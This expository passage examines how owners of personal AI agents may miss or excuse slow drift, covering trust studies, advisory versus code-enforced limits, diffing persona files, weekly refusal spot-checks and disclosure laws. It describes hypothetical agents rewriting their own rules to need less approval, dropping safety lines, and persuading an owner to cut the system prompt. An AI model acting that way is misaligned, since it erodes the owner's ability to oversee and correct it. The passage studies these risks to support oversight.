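Attempts to repair trust make most sense to people who know something has gone wrong. If such attempts could bring the computer level with the avatar, at least some of the avatar's advantage probably came from forgiveness. The effect of uncertainty fits either explanation, because people who find advice hard to judge may miss more errors, but may also feel less entitled to object to the errors they suspect.

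Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate the effect with a vocabulary task. For each of 96 foreign words, sixty participants guessed the meaning, heard an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the accuracy of their recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence of trust resilience for any of them.

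The two sets of experiments differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Every participant in the replication worked with all four agents, so after one or two had declined, people could have learned to expect it from the rest, however human they seemed. If the words were divided evenly, each agent gave only about six recommendations at each level of reliability, which left little time to become attached to it or form a habit. The last drop in reliability, to advice that was always wrong, may have been too obvious for appearance to matter. Marta, by contrast, has one agent, has used it for months and has never seen it fail completely.

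Those differences may also not matter, and the original effect may be smaller than it first seemed or absent. A small effect is easy to miss with only 60 people, so the replication doesn't rule out that people are more patient with humanlike agents. But it does mean the 2016 result isn't settled, especially for growth stories, which the 2016 study didn't test.

A vocabulary task of this kind could separate missing errors from excusing them. At the two middle levels, each agent gives both right and wrong recommendations. Researchers could count how often people reject each kind and calculate a sensitivity and a criterion for each agent. If people rejected fewer of both kinds from the human than from the computer, they would be applying a higher criterion for rejecting the human's recommendations. If they confused right and wrong recommendations more often with the human, they would be missing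 the human's errors.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has varied a growth story and measured whether people detect drift. The available studies each cover part of what such an experiment would need:

| Study | Gradual change | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Whitney | Color of a couch | Length of viewing, identity of the object | Noticing, color chosen |
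| Gino and Bazerman | Inflation of estimates | Gradual or sudden rise, payment | Approval, people's own estimates |
| de Visser and colleagues | Reliability of advice | How human the agent seemed | Trust |
| Hapsari and colleagues | Reliability of advice | How human the agent seemed, an introductory video | Trust, final choices |

The couch experiments measured noticing directly, but they involved no agent and nothing a person could approve of or forgive. The penny-jar studies involved conduct, but the people judging it had no relationship with whoever made the estimates, and the results did not replicate. The advice experiments had agents that got worse, but an agent can seem human without seeming to grow. OpenClaw's default files contain a story of growth in plain text, with no face or voice. All of these experiments were short, while the changes that worry people in companions and personal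 agents take weeks.

Research on "learning" labels is closer to a growth story, but it measures how much people rely on a system and mostly uses systems that are getting better. A large recent experiment on humanlike design is also only indirect evidence. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested different versions of a financial adviser chatbot on 1,256 people. People who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more and thought its advice was less risky. This pattern held for people with little financial knowledge, but those who knew a lot about finance thought the advice was riskier when the chatbot seemed more human.

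Perceived risk affects the criterion. If Marta thinks little can go wrong, she has less reason to flag a doubtful session. A chatbot that seems human might therefore lead a novice to excuse more, if it makes the risk seem lower. But the chatbot that Reani and colleagues studied did not drift in its behavior, so they could not observe whether anyone overlooked a change. They also did not describe the chatbot as growing, and someone who trusts a humanlike adviser from the first day may respond differently to one that seems to have matured.

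These results only partly support the argument that people miss slow change and that a growth story leads them to excuse the change they do notice. The evidence that people miss slow change is good for colors but weak for conduct. The claim about excuses assumes that a growth story affects people the way a human face or a learning label does. Even if both claims are true, the story might add little, because people who have missed a change have nothing to excuse.

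A direct test would have to include agents that don't change. Some owners would hear a growth story and others wouldn't. Half of each group would get an agent that slowly loosens a limit, and the other half would get one that stays the same. If an owner whose agent stayed the same reported a loosened limit, that would be a false alarm. If the growth story makes people excuse changes, owners who heard it should report fewer loosened limits whether or not their agent changed. If it makes them miss changes, their reports should depend less on whether their agent changed.

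Such a test could also separate the effect of the story from the effect of the change being gradual. The researchers could show other participants records of the same sessions in random order, so that a cautious session from April might come right after a careless one from August. If people who had heard the growth story did as well as everyone else with the shuffled records but worse with the ordered ones, the story would be making gradual change in particular harder to see. If they flagged fewer sessions in both orders but could still tell careless sessions from cautious ones, they would be excusing what they saw.

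## Would showing users the changes help more than fixed limits?

If a growth story keeps Marta from comparing Otto with how it behaved in April, someone could show her the comparison. If she has stopped looking, she may not read the comparison either, and it would be safer for the program to block certain actions regardless of Otto's output. No known trial has compared the two remedies, but they suit different kinds of change, so an owner may need both.

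### One email under two kinds of limit

Suppose Marta writes a rule in SOUL.md that Otto must ask before it sends an email in her name. When Otto drafts an email to her sister, the program gives the model the rule along with its memories, its notes on past errands and the recent conversation. The model then either asks Marta or calls the mail tool, which sends the email. This limit is advisory, and it can fail even if Marta never decides to lift it. The program may drop the rule when it condenses a long conversation, Otto may reword it, or a new model may interpret it less strictly.

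Marta could instead have someone build the rule into the mail tool. The model can still call the tool at any time, but the program holds every email as a draft until Marta presses a button. Otto's notes and persona file can't weaken this enforced limit, because the program doesn't read them. However, the rule has to be stored somewhere Otto can't edit.

As long as Otto keeps asking, Marta can't tell the two designs apart in conversation. Feng and colleagues found both in the programs they compared. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces it. Dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, sends whatever the model writes unless the model outputs a marker for "no action". An unwanted message at three in the morning would therefore mean that the developer's checks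 had a gap in Sentient, or that the model hadn't followed its instruction in GAIA, while dylan-heartbeat might be working as its developer intended.

Some limits combine the two designs. When a user replies to a suggestion from Leon, a model judges whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the program makes similar suggestions less often. The second step is reliable, but the model could mistake a reply like "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one.

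Code can easily check who an email is for, what time it is or how much a purchase costs, but it can't easily check whether advice is sound. When Otto stops sending Marta to the pharmacist and answers her question about blood pressure tablets itself, it uses no tool that a program could block. A vendor could have a second model review Otto's replies, but the limit would then depend on a model's judgment again.

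An enforced limit can also depend on the owner's attention. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten of its requests for permission, and Marta might press her button just as automatically. With a list of approved addresses, she would have fewer emails to check. Otto could write to the pharmacy without her approval, and the program would hold only emails to people who weren't on the list.

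In the interviews by Feng and colleagues, owners tended to set enforced limits only after something had gone wrong. The researchers want developers to build such limits into the frameworks that owners adapt. Examples include read-only modes, confirmation for individual actions and refusals stored as rules. They also want programs to show which behaviors code enforces, which are only instructions and which are defaults. With that information, Marta could learn in April that Otto was asking only because of a sentence in a text file.

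### Protective visibility

The simplest way to show owners what has changed would be to show them everything, but some leave an agent's letters and diaries alone out of respect for it. "Protective visibility", the principle that Feng and colleagues propose for such owners, would let them do so while keeping two things open to inspection and correction:

- records about the user, including the model's inferences, later revisions and what a request to forget actually removes
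- actions with consequences outside the relationship, such as purchases, public posts and messages to other people

The proposal draws on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. Marta may be happy for Otto to know about her health but not for Otto to mention it on a forum.

Users need to see the records partly because "forget" means different things in different programs. Leon marks a record as deleted but keeps it for a set period. Ombre Brain, a memory component, gradually archives memories unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. The memory of a quarrel that Marta would like Otto to forget could therefore last longer than a detail she wanted it to keep.

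Protective visibility would catch some kinds of drift. Suppose Otto's notes on Marta change from "wants to approve emails" to "is comfortable with me handling emails". That is an inference about her, so she could see and correct it. But if Otto writes in its diary, "I have learned when I don't need to ask," the sentence is about Otto, so the proposal wouldn't require her to look at it.

An owner might do better to choose which texts to check by what the program does with them rather than by whom they describe. Feng and colleagues found no code in dylan-heartbeat that gives the agent's diary back to the model, so the owner would lose little oversight by leaving that diary private. Pulse does give its agent's episodes back to the model, and those can influence what it does next. An owner who wanted to respect her agent's privacy could leave a diary like dylan-heartbeat's unread and still check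 episodes like Pulse's.

Feng and colleagues have not tested their proposal. Even if it worked as they intend, it would only make the records available, and an inattentive owner might never open them.

### Checks an owner could run herself

Marta could keep a dated copy of SOUL.md and compare it with the current file once a month. Free programs can compare two text files line by line and highlight the differences. The result might look like this:

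| April 3 | August 3 |
|---|---|
| Ask Marta before sending any email in her name. | Use good judgment about when to ask Marta before sending an email. |
| Refer questions about medicines to the pharmacist. | (no such line) |

The comparison restores a baseline Marta might not have remembered. Dated copies of MJ Rathbun's persona file would also have shown when the instruction not to stand down was added, which its operator couldn't say. But a comparison of SOUL.md can't show a change in the vendor's model, and Marta would have to compare the memory files separately.

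A notice of each self-edit would reach her sooner. OpenClaw's template already includes an instruction for the agent to report changes to SOUL.md, but nothing enforces it. A small program monitoring the file could send the notice whether or not Otto remembered to. The notice should quote the old and new lines, because Otto might describe the edit as a step in its development.

Marta could check Otto's behavior directly by repeating, word for word each week, 20 requests that Otto always refused in April. If Otto now complies with each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that Otto complies at least once in a weekly check is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

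| Rate of compliance | Chance of seeing it in one check | Chance of seeing it in four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 99% | almost 100% |

A single check can come back clean even if Otto sometimes complies. If it complied 14% of the time, it would refuse all 20 requests in about one check out of twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Several clean weeks are stronger evidence, provided Otto hasn't changed over that time.

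False alarms are possible too. If Otto complied 1% of the time from the start, about nine of Marta's checks each year would show at least one compliance even though nothing had changed. She could reduce false alarms by running the set several times in April to learn Otto's usual rate. The calculation also assumes that the loosened limit affects all the requests equally. If the limit has loosened only for medicines and none of the 20 requests mentions them, she could repeat the test for years without finding the fault.

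The test has to include Otto's current persona file and memories, since a fresh chat without them would test only the vendor's model. It should also run on a copy of Otto with the tools disconnected. Otherwise Otto might carry out a harmful request, or save the test in its notes and behave differently the next time. A lay operator would probably need someone to automate the test so that it runs with one click.

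If the test showed a change, Marta could repeat it with April's files. If Otto refused everything again over several runs, the files would be the likely cause. If it still complied, she would have reason to suspect the model, the program or their settings.

Even with these checks, she could excuse what she finds, for example by reading the August line about good judgment as proof that Otto has matured. Writing down in April why Otto should refuse each request might help, because in August she could read her earlier reasons alongside Otto's new answer. No known study has tested whether lay operators would keep up such checks or act on the results.

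### Warnings, reminders and prompts to reflect

Tests of simpler warnings suggest that a warning works better when it contains something the user doesn't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. One group saw no notice, and another saw a label marking the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

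Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 points with the label alone, and only 6.3 points when people had seen the instructions. Nearly everyone who saw only the label remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. But at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

By the same reasoning, telling Marta that Otto is an AI would add nothing, while telling her that Otto deleted a line about medicines on July 9 might change what she does. This goes well beyond the evidence, though. The participants had one short conversation with a stranger's chatbot, and the researchers measured whether it persuaded them, not whether they noticed a change. People who learn that a campaign is trying to manipulate them also have a reason to resist it, and Marta may not see any such reason with Otto.

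A reminder may have more effect when the chatbot gives it. US participants in *CompanionSim* (2026) found chatbots less likable, and had less cognitive trust in them, when the chatbots made statements about being an AI. Cognitive trust usually means confidence in someone's competence and reliability, so these reminders might make people check more. But these participants also disliked chatbots that behaved like companions, which suggests they differed from people who seek out such chatbots.

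For those people, reminders may do little good. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, made this case in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they fear that reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people may confide in chatbots because they believe non-humans won't judge or tease them. A reminder could then encourage the confiding and attachment it was meant to reduce. The paper argues this without testing it, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

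Evidence on whether plainer wording helps is mixed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two recent studies in which humanlike or trust-related language made no overall difference to how people judged AI products, but adds that the effect may depend on the technology and the wording. By contrast, PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that framing had a modest effect even on people who knew the chatbot wasn't human. None of these studies concerns stories about growth, so it is unclear whether removing "You're becoming someone" from OpenClaw's template would make owners more watchful.

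Another option, proposed by Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, is to prompt users to reflect at four moments: before a conversation, while confidence is building, when a habit may have shifted, and before acting on advice. At the start, a user would decide whether the system is serving as a tool, an adviser or a friend. Later she might ask it for the strongest argument against her view. Before a high-stakes decision, she would wait for a set time and check with an independent source.

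Whenever Otto asks for more freedom, Marta could follow the last rule by waiting a day and talking to someone other than Otto before she agrees. She could do this and still believe that Otto is growing. Like the other proposals, the rule is untested.

### What current law requires

Most of the relevant rules are about whether people know they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on August 2, 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know this. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users this only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time for a break.

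SB 243 does not require operators to tell users that a companion's behavior has changed. Feng and colleagues criticize the law's focus on disclosure, because the women they interviewed already knew their companions were AI and still experienced them as independent. The law covers whoever "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to users in California, which clearly includes a company like Luka. It is less clear who the operator would be if Marta ran Otto on her own computer with open-source software and a rented model.

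A newer California law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", comes closer to regulating change. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it replaces SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most new duties starting that July. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), operators that allow child users must assess the risks to children before releasing a "substantially modified" chatbot, meaning one with an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

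That definition fits a vendor's update much better than the slow effect of stored notes, but another part of the law addresses memory. By default, a child's companion may not use past conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change this setting. The law also has something close to a rule against loosened constraints. For users aged 16 and over, it refers to guardrails against the "degradation" of safety measures, such as controls that stop a chatbot from using its memory to extend earlier conversations on risky subjects.

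The law also covers part of the self-discovery story. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. The law does not list claims that the chatbot is learning or growing up, so the chatbot could still tell a child a story about maturing.

Adults get these protections only if an operator chooses not to determine users' ages and applies the children's rules to everyone. Even then, although the operator must assess a major update, the law doesn't require it to show Marta what changed or let her compare the old and new behavior side by side.

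### What the remedies cost

Users pay less attention to notices when they get too many. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs about every thirty minutes, so a notice after each run would give Marta 48 a day. She would soon dismiss them without reading, including the one about medicines. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. A program could limit its notices to changes in permissions and boundaries, but someone would have to decide in advance which lines count as boundaries. This is hard in SOUL.md, which mixes boundaries with notes on tone.

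Inspection can also damage something the owner values. If she wants her agent to have a private correspondence, reading the letters spoils it, even if she finds nothing wrong. But the letters go to real people, who haven't agreed to receive unchecked letters. The program could record who each letter goes to and when, without showing her the contents. That would reveal a sudden burst of letters to strangers, but not a change in what the agent tells its usual pen pals.

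A saved persona file has a less obvious drawback. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change to their companion could be reversed got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, whereas those who chose to end the relationship showed more signs of closure. If a vendor has replaced the model, restoring April's SOUL.md may not bring back Otto's earlier behavior. Marta could spend weeks editing a file that hadn't caused the change, which is another reason to find the cause before trying to undo it.

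Fixed limits can be painful when someone else imposes them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors a much-needed intervention, but they report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". A limit that Marta sets herself is easier to accept, though it can still block changes she wants. If Otto has become good at dealing with the pharmacy, having to approve every email wastes her time and gives her a reason to switch the limit off.

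Marta could keep the limit and add the pharmacy to the list of approved addresses, which would give Otto more freedom without opening the rest of her mail. She should make that choice, not Otto. An enforced limit holds whatever an agent says to the program, but the agent can still persuade its owner to change it. One of Feng's interviewees cut her system prompt at her agent's suggestion. The day's wait before granting Otto more freedom would be most useful here, because the program will apply whatever Marta decides.
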